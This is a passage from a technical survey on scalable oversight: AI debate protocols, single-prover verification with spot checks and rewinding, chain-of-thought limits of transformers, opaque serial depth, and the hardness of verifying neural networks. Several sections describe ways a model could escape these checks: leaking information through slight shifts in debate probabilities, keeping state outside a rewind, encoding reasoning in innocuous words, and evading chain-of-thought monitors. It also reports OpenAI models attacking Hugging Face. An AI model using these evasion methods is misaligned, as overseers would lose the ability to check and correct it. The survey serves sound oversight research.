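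Barnes praised the technical work in the same discussion, but thought it should not much change anyone's view of how serious the problem of obfuscated arguments is. A judge could always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. She and Christiano had asked how to do this without also rejecting honest arguments that are long and fragile, and prover-estimator debate rejects those too. Barnes also conceded that the problem might be rarer than the physics debates suggested. Her recipe might not work for every claim, and her honest debaters could perhaps have made more use of independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed with her assessment, and hoped for more debate experiments with people and for datasets designed to probe obfuscated arguments.

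### Fractional block sensitivity

The three researchers who corrected the proof then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes debates in which Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. Bob can object that her conclusion depends too delicately on these answers, and if he is right, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities explained below, and the debate moves to it. After d splits, a person judges the remaining subclaim.

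Bob's test relies on fractional block sensitivity, which theorists had already studied for other reasons. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims such that reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this. An argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity, calculated from the true answers, is at most ρ.

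Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's main claim is false, the subclaims she has lied about form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would reverse her conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so Bob picks a lie with probability at least 1/ρ, even if he doesn't know which subclaims are lies.

Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support the claim. If there is really no majority, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so checking one of the 66 at random finds a lie with probability at least 17/66, or just over 1/4. This corresponds to ρ = 4. If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single false report would overturn the majority, so a random check might have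 only a 1/50 chance of finding it, and ρ = 50. If a claim needs all 99 papers to support it, ρ = 99.

The differences grow quickly when the subclaims rest on further subclaims. The last column of the table shows ρ³, roughly the number of debates needed to catch a lie in an argument three levels deep.

| Alice's claim at each level | ρ | Chance of catching a lie in one check | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
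| 66 of 99 subclaims are true, and a majority is enough | 4 | 1/4 | 64 |
| 50 of 99 are true, and a majority is enough | 50 | 1/50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 are true, and all are needed | 99 | 1/99 | 970,299 |

A single debate proves little, because a lying Alice may survive it 63 times out of 64. At those odds, about 300 debates are enough to catch her with 99% probability, and each debate puts one question to a person. An argument with 99 subclaims at each of three levels ends in 99³ = 970,299 questions, and random checking is then no better than asking a person every one of them.

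The new guarantee is for the worst case, which here means it holds for each question and not just on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. Bob can use the same sampling rule against every possible Alice. An honest Alice wins every debate if she has an argument with low enough ρ and knows the answer to every subclaim. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to make training more stable, but the paper reports no training experiments.

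Stable arguments also give some protection against mistakes by the judge. In the earlier debate about primes, Alice could win if the judge held one mistaken belief. To overturn the majority at every level of the 66-of-99 argument, she would need the judge to be wrong about at least 17³ = 4,913 of the final questions. This protection is weaker if people make the same mistake systematically, because Alice writes the questions and could word thousands of them to trigger it.

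### Why no protocol can do better with a black box

Li and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound for arguments d levels deep that end in distinct questions and have fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ at every split. To reach the right verdict with probability of at least 90%, Bob and the judge together must make at least 0.8 × ρᵈ queries to the oracle that represents human judgement. With three levels, this is 52 queries for ρ = 4 and about 776,000 for the argument that needs all 99 subclaims at every level. The bound applies to any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box, even if Bob is honest and can see the whole argument.

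The proof compares two situations that look nearly the same to Bob and the judge. Suppose the claim is true, and Bob and the judge make m queries. Because the argument as a whole has fractional block sensitivity of at least ρᵈ, there is a set of final answers that they query with probability at most m/ρᵈ, even though changing those answers would reverse the conclusion. Now suppose these answers are changed, so the claim is false, and Alice sends the same messages as before. Unless Bob or the judge queries one of the changed answers, they see exactly what they saw when the claim was true, so the verdict is the same.

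The lower bound is consistent with doubly efficient debate, in which the judge makes a constant number of queries. The bound counts Bob's queries as well as the judge's, and in doubly efficient debate Bob has to work out what a person would say at every step.

The result makes Barnes's objection harder to answer. If every step of a long argument must hold, no protocol of this kind can check it with little computation, even when the argument is honest. One alternative is to find a different argument for the same claim. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that stable arguments exist when there are enough independent pieces of evidence, though someone must then establish that the evidence is independent. Mathematical proofs usually need every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker for them and reserving debate for less precise claims.

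The other way is to give up the black-box assumption. The bound assumes that Bob can learn about the final answers only by querying them, but a real model might understand a subject well enough to find the flaw directly. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use this. They doubt that the methods behind IP = PSPACE would help, because these would require something like reading the code that produces human judgement. Some single-prover protocols avoid the bound by assuming that the oracle has algebraic structure.

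### What a correct verdict does not control

Even if debate guaranteed correct verdicts, a debater would still have some freedom in how to argue. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many true arguments may support the same correct verdict. A debater can select, frame and order them for reasons unrelated to the question. For example, a debater who correctly argues that a drug works might cite only trials that also make its manufacturer look good. The judge would be right about the drug but might think too highly of the company.

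Holland and colleagues studied how Alice can convey information about something the judge did not ask about in doubly efficient debate, where her probabilities only have to be approximately right. She can do this by shifting them slightly, without affecting her chance of winning. Each round may reveal very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, they propose checking for deviations that persist over several rounds. This gives the judge more work. It limits the strategy they studied but doesn't guarantee that the transcript conveys nothing else.

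## Checking a single AI without an opponent

Debate works only if one debater argues for the truth and is capable enough to expose the other. A developer may not have such a pair, since two copies of the same model may share a flaw, and a weaker but more trusted model may lose to a stronger one that lies. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) therefore studied what a judge can check with a single untrusted AI. They wanted the honest prover to run in polynomial time, and the judge to do far less work and make few oracle queries.

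### Why no method covers every computation

As an earlier section showed, a single prover cannot convince a judge that a person would approve of all 2ⁿ possible outputs. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves a similar limit for computations small enough for the prover to carry out. If a computation takes t steps and can consult a random oracle at each step, no protocol lets the judge check every such computation with a number of oracle queries that grows more slowly than t.

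The proof again changes an answer that the judge is unlikely to check. For example, a computation might ask a million yes-or-no questions and report whether the number of "yes" answers is even. Changing any one answer makes a true claim false, and a judge with 1,000 queries has a one-in-a-thousand chance of asking the question whose answer changed. A cheating prover can run the honest prover's program with the old answer and send the same messages as before.

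The cheating prover needs hardly more computing power than the honest one, so cryptography doesn't help. It only stops provers that lack the computing power to break it.

### Spot checks on robust computations

In the parity example, changing any one answer changes the output. Chen and colleagues restrict the problem to ε-robust computations, whose output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

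Suppose a computation uses a million human answers, and its output stays the same if up to 1% of them change. A prover claims a false output and supplies a list of a million answers that leads to it. The output would be correct if 10,000 or fewer of those answers were wrong, so more than 10,000 must be wrong, and an answer picked at random is wrong with probability above 1%. The judge picks some at random and puts the same questions to people. The chance that k checks find no wrong answer is below 0.99ᵏ, which is 37% for 100 checks, 13% for 200 and less than one in a million for 1,400. In general, if the computation tolerates changes in a fraction ε of the answers, 2/ε checks leave a cheating prover at most about a 14% chance of escaping detection, however long the computation is.

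Two problems remain. The prover must fix its list before it learns which answers the judge will check, and the judge needs evidence that the list leads to the claimed output. One of Chen and colleagues' protocols solves the first with a hash tree. A hash function turns data into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint. The prover hashes its answers in pairs, then hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint is left, which it sends to the judge. To reveal one answer out of a million, it sends that answer and about 20 other fingerprints, from which the judge recomputes the final one. For the second problem, the prover uses a 1992 protocol by Joe Kilian to show, in a short exchange, that it has a list that matches this final fingerprint and produces the claimed output.

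Chen and colleagues also give protocols that work without cryptography, against provers with unlimited computing power. The judge has to do more work in these protocols. Its running time grows with ε times the number of oracle answers, and it needs more queries when later questions depend on earlier answers.

### Oracles that are polynomials

Chen and colleagues' other way around the impossibility result works for any computation but requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to two polynomials, G for the questions and F for the answers, so that G(1) is the first question, F(1) is its answer, and so on. The judge picks a random number u, asks the prover for G(u) and F(u), and queries the oracle once to check that its answer to G(u) is F(u). If any listed answer is false, F differs from the polynomial that gives the oracle's true answers, and the two can agree at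 only a small fraction of the possible values of u. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 1,000 and 2¹²⁸ possible values of u, the judge misses a false answer with probability below 10⁻²⁹. The commitments are secure if a certain lattice problem is hard.

A database can be turned into such an oracle, because some polynomial agrees with it at every address. But the judge has to query that polynomial at points that are not addresses, and computing one of those values from scratch requires reading the whole database. This approach doesn't work for human judgement, because a person cannot answer questions at such points.

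### Rewinding the model

Whoever runs an AI model can save its state and restore it later. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, 2026) use this in what they call rewindable interactive proofs. The judge can return the prover to any earlier point in the exchange and continue from there, and the prover does not remember the part that was undone.

Rewinding replaces the hash tree. The prover works out the full record of its computation but does not send it. For each entry the judge wants to read, it restores the prover to the moment it finished the record and asks for that entry. The prover never sees two requests together, so its replies must come from one fixed record. Fresh copies of a debater are useful in cross-examination for the same reason.

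The judge still has to confirm that the record is a valid run of the computation without reading all of it. The prover therefore encodes the record so that changing even one entry changes a large share of the encoded version, and the judge applies algebraic tests to a few places in it. The proof of IP = PSPACE uses related methods, which fail when a claim depends on an oracle. The algebra works here because the prover applies it only to the logic gates and treats the oracle's answers as ordinary inputs. The judge checks those answers by sampling about 1/ε of them, as before.

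The judge processes the circuit only once. After that, the time it needs for each check depends mainly on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε. The honest prover's work is proportional to the size of the computation. The guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, which Guan and colleagues consider an advantage now that work by AI is casting doubt on hardness assumptions. They cite the AI-discovered results on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and an algorithm for attacking elliptic-curve cryptography that works if those results are correct.

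The guarantee fails if the prover can store anything that the judge does not rewind. For example, if the model can write to a file outside the saved state, it can record that the judge asked for entry 500. After the next rewind, it can read the file and switch to a different false record that agrees with what it said about entry 500. A network connection, another running copy of the model, or a live website that the model can post to could serve the same purpose, although the theorem would treat the website as a fixed oracle.

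### The experiments with rewinding

Guan and colleagues measured how much computing their protocol requires on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that takes only six bright pixels of an image and identifies the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Each computation ran the classifier on many random six-pixel samples of one image and reported whether a majority of its outputs matched a given digit. The number of samples ranged from 256 to 2²⁶ (about 67 million).

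The judge needed a median of 74 to 80 oracle queries at every size. The computations had a robustness of about 0.31, and (1 − 0.31)⁷⁷ is already less than 2⁻⁴¹. Checking became faster than direct evaluation at about seven million views. At 67 million views, the judge took 1.9 milliseconds and direct evaluation took 16 milliseconds. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation.

These timings understate the benefit in one respect. Guan and colleagues had computed the classifier's answers in advance, so each query was a table lookup that took a fraction of a nanosecond. If every query meant running a large model or asking a person, checking would save time on much smaller computations. However, the task did not need a prover. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the judge could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol is useful when a computation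 processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, but they did not test such a case. They also selected 50 images whose votes were far from evenly split, and ignored the overhead of saving and restoring the prover, although restoring a large model means copying its state.

A second experiment compared rewinding with Flock, a fast cryptographic proof system for computations without an oracle. Guan and colleagues kept Flock's underlying proof and replaced its cryptography with rewinding. On batches of evaluations of a standard hash function, this made the prover about 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. The largest batch took 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8. Part of the gain comes from a lower security level. A cheating Flock prover can retry in private until a false proof passes, so Flock needs a high security level and targets 128 bits. A rewound prover gets only one attempt in front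 of the judge, so 40 bits are enough. Unlike Flock, rewinding also requires the judge to control the prover's machine.

### Whether human judgement is robust

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural condition when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so a result that a few different answers would overturn does not mean much. Where a task is not robust, they suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

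Their opening example shows a difficulty with this. An AI writes a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. If there are 10,000 passages and one is bad, the prover needs to lie about only that one, so random checks save the judge no work. Asking five people about each passage produces 50,000 answers, but the prover can hide the bad passage by misreporting three of them, which is a smaller fraction than one in 10,000. Redundancy corrects occasional mistakes by the people answering, but it doesn't help when the truth of a claim depends on one passage. The judge could settle for a weaker claim, such as that fewer than 2% of the passages are bad. That claim is robust as long as the true share is not close to 2%.

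Robustness is also a stricter requirement than the low fractional block sensitivity that newer debate protocols require. A computation is not robust if its conclusion depends on one known answer out of a million, but a judge can still check that answer.

Inconsistent answers cause a different problem. The protocols assume that a question always gets the same answer, and the judge rejects after a single mismatch. If people answered differently the second time on 2% of questions, an honest prover would pass 200 checks with probability 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%. The judge could allow some mismatches, but ε would then have to be clearly larger than 2%. Idealising the checker in this way is common. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that most work on verifying model outputs either uses verification for training or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes.

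The judge also needs the whole procedure in advance, written as a circuit. This prevents the prover from choosing which questions people answer, although it may have written the text they are asked about. In a debate, the judge doesn't need to know how to solve the problem, because the debater supplies the argument. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check tasks that nobody knows how to describe as a computation, and which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

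### Models trained to prove their answers

Human judgement is not needed when the correct answer has a mathematical definition. For such tasks, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model to answer a question and then prove to a fixed, hand-written verifier that its answer is correct.

The test task was finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose the model answers 18 for 252 and 198. It can prove this by also giving the numbers 4 and −5. The verifier checks that 18 divides both 252 and 198, and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 must divide the left side of that equation, so it must divide 18 and can't be larger than 18. A small transformer trained this way gave a correct answer with a proof the verifier accepted for 96% of inputs.

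The verifier's soundness holds in the worst case. On every input, no model can get a wrong answer accepted except with a small probability s. The model's ability to prove its answers is measured only on average, over inputs from some distribution. If the verifier accepts a share β of the model's answers on that distribution, at least a share β − s of all its answers are correct. A user can rely on a particular answer that the verifier has accepted, which a benchmark score of 90% would not justify. If the verifier rejects an answer, the user has to try again or find a better model.

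Amit and colleagues analyse two training methods. In the first, transcript learning, the model imitates successful exchanges between an honest prover and the verifier. They prove that this converges under assumptions that include convexity, which neural network training does not satisfy. The second is reinforcement learning that rewards the model when the verifier accepts. They regard the now widespread reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as an implementation of this second method. But many rewards used in practice come from unsound checks. For example, a wrong program can pass all its unit tests.

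In principle the approach covers every task that has an interactive proof, including every problem in PSPACE. Someone still has to write a verifier for the task and prove it sound, and training has to produce a model that can act as the prover.

### Proofs that a model was learned well

A buyer may want to know whether a model is good overall, not just whether one answer is right. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a seller who claims to have collected good data and trained a good model. The buyer can test the model on fresh examples and find that it is 80% accurate, but can't tell from this whether 80% is close to the best possible or whether a more careful seller would have reached 95%.

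*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) studies how a seller could prove to a judge that a model's error is close to the lowest achievable within a given class of models. The judge has some labelled data and must accept such a model and reject one that is clearly worse. The aim is for the judge to need less data, or data that is easier to get, than it would need to train a model itself.

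How much the prover helps depends on the class of functions. For one class that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed, a single message from the prover lets the judge check a result with far fewer examples than learning would take. They also give a multi-round protocol for functions that are well described by a few parities, where a parity is whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd. In that protocol, the prover may choose inputs and obtain their labels, while the judge needs only randomly drawn examples. For a third class, checking takes nearly as many examples as learning, so the prover barely helps.

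*PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (2022) proves a general limit on how much data checking can save. The number of examples needed to learn a class grows in proportion to its VC dimension d, a measure of how many different patterns the class can fit. The number the judge needs for checking always grows at least as fast as √d. If d is a million, checking can therefore reduce the data needed by a factor of about a thousand at best, ignoring constants and the required accuracy.

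These results are hard to apply to a large language model because nobody knows the best achievable error for one. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), work of this kind mostly verifies that a prover carried out a specific learning algorithm, and does not evaluate an opaque model whose training is unknown. The guarantee also covers only average error on the distribution the judge samples from, so a model that fails badly on one rare input can still pass.

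## What a transformer can compute without writing its steps down

Many of the guarantees described so far hold even if the AI has unlimited computing power. Real language models are far weaker, especially in what they can work out between one word and the next. Nearly all of them are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before answering a hard question, they usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. If a calculation is too long to finish without these steps, anyone who reads them has a chance to see it.

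### One pass through the network

A transformer produces each token in a single pass over all the text so far. It represents every token as a list of numbers and updates these lists in a fixed number of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which gives every token a weighted average of information from other tokens, and a small network that then processes each token separately. A layer handles all tokens at once, but the layers must run one after another.

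In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that one such pass can compute only functions in TC⁰, the class of problems that threshold circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can solve. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and tests whether at least k of them (or at most k) are 1. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, and constant depth means that this length does not grow with the length of the input.

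For example, a threshold circuit can tell whether the number of ones among n bits is odd. One row of gates tests whether there are at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to n ones. The next row combines these results to test for "at least 1 but not at least 2", "at least 3 but not at least 4" and so on, and a last gate tests whether any of these holds. A longer input needs more gates but no more rows.

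The proof assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that each position stores at most c·log₂ n bits, where n is the number of input tokens and c is a constant. A position can then be in at most nᶜ states. A table of polynomial size can list the result of any calculation on one or two positions, and a circuit of depth three can look up that result. The only other operation in a layer is adding contributions from all n positions, which a threshold circuit can do in constant depth. Each layer therefore adds a fixed amount of depth, so the whole pass has constant depth.

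*Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to numbers with far more digits than any practical model uses. By contrast, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies models that store a fixed number of bits per number and round after every addition, as real hardware does. It proves that one pass of such a model is weaker still, and on long enough inputs cannot determine whether the number of ones is odd.

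### A serial task

Suppose five objects sit in places A to E, and a list of n instructions rearranges them, for example by swapping the objects in two places. The task is to find the final arrangement. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) uses a version of this puzzle to test models. The order of the instructions matters. If A, B and C hold objects 1, 2 and 3, swapping A with B and then B with C leaves 2, 3, 1, while the opposite order leaves 3, 1, 2.

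In 1986 David Barrington proved that this task is complete for NC¹, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to log n. A constant-depth threshold circuit for the task would therefore give one for every problem in NC¹. So the claim that a transformer cannot do the task in one pass, for long enough lists, depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ is strictly smaller than NC¹. Barrington's proof needs at least five objects. Order also matters with three or four, but their permutations form solvable groups, so constant-depth threshold circuits can do the task, as *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) explains.

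The task becomes easy if the model writes down the arrangement after each instruction, because each new arrangement then depends only on the previous one and the next instruction. There are 120 possible arrangements and 120 possible instructions, so a table with 14,400 entries covers every case, and a transformer with one or two layers is enough.

Li, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on this task. Without written steps, the models were right about 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among five objects. With written steps, they solved it well. Written steps also give a model more to learn from, which could have explained the improvement, so the researchers trained other models to predict the intermediate arrangements without being able to write them down and use them. Those models did not solve the task, which suggests that the benefit came from the extra serial computation.

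### How much writing helps

The same paper proves that a transformer that writes T tokens can imitate any Boolean circuit with T gates. Each token records the output of one gate. In the next pass, attention fetches the two values that the next gate needs, and the rest of the layer computes that gate's output. Every written token goes back in at the first layer, so the model can use its full depth again.

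*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that transformers that write polynomially many tokens can solve exactly the problems in P. They cannot solve problems outside P, because polynomially many passes take only polynomial time. The proof that they can solve every problem in P uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified architecture. It shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

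A very short chain of thought adds little. If the model writes only about log₂ n bits, there are only about n possible texts, and a shallow circuit can try them all in parallel. Length alone doesn't help either. Li, Liu and colleagues use their theory to explain why, in an earlier experiment, a model that wrote only dots before its answer did no better than one that answered at once, since the dots contain no intermediate results.

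### What this means for oversight

In an ordinary transformer, later passes can also read hidden values from earlier positions. But each layer can read only what the layer below it produced, so hidden information moves only to higher layers. Only the chosen token returns from the last layer to the first. Generating a thousand tokens therefore does not allow a thousand passes' worth of hidden serial work, so a sufficiently long serial calculation has to go through the text.

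The limit applies to every possible setting of the weights, including any that training produces. A model that fails on some lists of permutations might still succeed on nearly all of them, but for this task random lists are as hard as any others. To randomize any list, we choose a random permutation for each gap between neighbors, then merge it into the permutation before the gap and its inverse into the one after. These additions cancel out, so the list still composes to the same result. We then merge one more random permutation into the end, which makes the new list completely random and is easy to undo afterwards. A shallow circuit that was right on 90% of random lists could therefore solve any list by working on several randomized copies at once and taking the majority answer.

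Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits also cannot solve some planning problems. If a harmful plan needs many dependent steps, part of the planning should appear in the text the model writes. This kind of evidence has already been useful. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher quoted in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026), says that reading chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct what happened when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

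But the theorem describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, and real models have dozens of layers. A model could compose neighbouring permutations in pairs, then compose the results in pairs, and so on. A million instructions need only 20 rounds. If one layer can carry out one round, a model with 26 layers could in principle handle 67 million instructions, far more than would fit in its input. The conjecture therefore does not rule out a real model doing this task without writing its steps down, although a trained model might not learn the method.

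The argument is stronger for calculations with no known parallel shortcut, such as squaring a number a million times and keeping only the remainder after division by a large number whose factors are unknown. Whether such a calculation fits into one pass depends on the model's depth.

### Measuring unseen serial computation

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a measure called opaque serial depth. They treat the whole system as a circuit whose gates do simple arithmetic on at most two numbers, and mark the points where it produces readable text. They then take the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path in that circuit that avoids the marked points. For example, adding 1,024 numbers counts as ten steps, because a circuit can repeatedly add them in pairs.

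Finding the shallowest circuit is infeasible, so researchers calculate upper bounds on its depth. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, these range from 4,490 steps for the smallest model analysed, which has one billion parameters, to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The length of the text has little effect on the bound, and doubling it adds only eight steps for the smallest model.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count differently. They allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, and their bound for the same small Gemma model is only 1,954. The absolute numbers therefore mean little, but models counted in the same way can be compared. For a standard transformer with L layers, lists of d numbers and a text of S tokens, their estimate is roughly

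L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 100 layers, d = 16,384 and a text of about a million tokens would have a depth of 9,300. Doubling d raises this only to 9,700, while doubling the number of layers doubles it.

By this count, no open reasoning model has a depth above 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Among open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token, so a model that uses 16 times as many is about twice as deep. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth will double every three to four years if training compute keeps growing at its past rate.

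A depth of 17,000 overstates the number of reasoning steps, because it also counts routine arithmetic. Each layer of the small Gemma model contributes between 73 and 79 steps, mostly to add up long lists of numbers. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 12,200 steps come from repeatedly rescaling small tables, which uses nothing the model has learned. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their measure. They also acknowledge that a model could do some harmful things without much hidden serial reasoning.

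### Designs that avoid the limit

The limit depends on information returning to the first layer only as text. Several designs remove this restriction.

| Design | What returns to earlier layers | Effect on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Written tokens | That of one pass |
| Looped transformer, which runs its layers k times per token | Hidden values, within one token | Multiplied by k |
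| Latent reasoning, which feeds hidden values back in place of tokens | Hidden values, at every step | Multiplied by the number of steps |
| Hidden memory kept between conversations | Stored hidden values | No fixed limit |

A latent-reasoning model that takes 1,000 steps has 1,000 times the depth of a single pass. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), looped transformers, which reason without writing their steps down, can carry out every deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations. Keeping the reasoning in text is therefore a design choice that developers could reverse.

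### Whether the text can be understood

The theorems require intermediate results to pass through the text, but not in a form that people can understand. In the permutation task, a model could assign an arbitrary word to each of the 120 arrangements, and writing "apple, river, seven" would work as well as listing the objects. A model might also hide the real calculation in the word choices of a plausible explanation. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah note that transformers can do this undetectably, and expect that fine-tuning would eventually teach a model to do it.

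The reason to expect readable text is that models first learn to predict human writing, so they tend to use words in their usual senses. Later training rewards correct answers, which weakens this tendency because the text then only has to be useful to the model. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately leave the effect of later training out of their measure, counting text as readable if the model originally learned it from human material, even if it has since been garbled. This lets a developer calculate the depth before training starts, but the result doesn't establish whether a person will be able to follow the reasoning.

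OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, raised both concerns. Kahn reported that part of the model uses a looped design, and that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the method further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card on a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can judge the model's behaviour from its chain of thought.

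Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed significantly, but say the cause is unclear. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. OpenAI reports that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Its evidence comes mainly from tests that instructed the models to do so. OpenAI has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text, and takes this as a sign that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

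## The hardness of verifying properties of neural networks

Someone who has a model's weights might try to prove that it behaves acceptably on every input, instead of checking its answers one at a time. The standard version of this problem is to decide, given a network, a set of allowed inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output. For an image classifier, the allowed inputs might be all versions of one photo of a stop sign in which no pixel changes by more than 1%. The forbidden outputs would be those in which some other label scores higher than "stop sign".

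For ReLU networks, this question is NP-complete when linear inequalities describe both sets. Proving a network safe is therefore coNP-complete. Guy Katz and colleagues published this result in 2017, but both halves of their proof had gaps. Sälzer and Lange fixed them in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of a 2021 paper.

One half of the proof shows that the problem is in NP. A bad input can serve as a certificate only if its coordinates, which are real numbers, are short enough to write down, and the 2017 paper did not show that they could be. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of whether each ReLU unit is on (it passes its sum through) or off (it outputs zero). Once this list is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can check in polynomial time whether a bad input fits the list. Trying every list takes about a million such calculations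 for 20 ReLU units and 2³⁰⁰ for 300 units.

### A formula written as a network

The other half translates satisfiability into a question about networks. Each variable of the formula becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃).

If at least one of the three literals is true, the amounts subtracted inside the brackets add up to at least 1, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause has value 1. The only assignment that makes the clause false is x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0, for which the ReLU outputs 1 and the clause has value 0. The network adds the values of all m clauses, and the total is m exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

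But a network also accepts fractions. If every input is 1/2, the amounts subtracted in each clause add up to 3/2, so every clause has the value 1 even if the formula is unsatisfiable. To rule this out, the network computes a further output for each variable x:

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2.

This is the distance between x and 1/2, minus 1/2. It is zero when x is 0 or 1, −0.3 when x is 0.3, and −1/2 when x is 1/2. The corresponding term in the 2017 proof did not exclude some fractions.

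For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the forbidden output is a clause total of m together with a zero for every variable. Some input produces this output exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The network needs only 2n + m ReLU units, so the translation is fast. A fast algorithm that answered the verification question for every network would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly, and P would equal NP.

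### Restricted networks and approximate answers

Verification remains hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It is also NP-hard when weights and constants can take only three values (zero, one fixed positive number and one fixed negative number). The difficulty comes from the arrangement of the weights, which encodes a formula in these proofs.

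Limiting the number of inputs helps more. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear on each, so a verifier can examine the regions one by one. With d inputs and one hidden layer of n units, there are at most about nᵈ regions. For 1,000 units, that is a million regions with two inputs but 10³⁰ with ten. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this enumeration is essentially the best possible method if the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is unproven, holds. It also shows, under a weaker assumption, that the exponent must grow with d. If the number of layers can grow, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input.

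Froese and colleagues proved that even estimating a network's maximum output to within a constant factor is NP-hard, however large the factor. This is because such an estimate would reveal whether the maximum is zero or positive, which is already NP-hard to decide. For example, an estimate that is correct to within a factor of a million must be zero if the maximum is zero and positive if the maximum is positive.

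Real networks compute with numbers of limited precision, and developers often use even fewer bits to save memory, which is called quantisation. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2020) proved a PSPACE-hardness result, which suggested that quantised networks are harder to verify than exact ones. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, attribute the increase to the language for specifying properties, which can refer to individual bits. They show that even with such properties, the problem is still NP-complete when the network comes with a fixed precision. In the PSPACE result, the number of bits is a separate part of the input, so a few digits can specify enormously long numbers.

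### Why the problem is not undecidable

Under Rice's theorem, published in 1953, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless every computable function has the property or none does. The proof relies on programs that may run forever. A finite network performs a fixed number of operations on each input, so the theorem does not apply to it. An algorithm that tries every combination of on and off units always finishes, though it can take too long to be practical.

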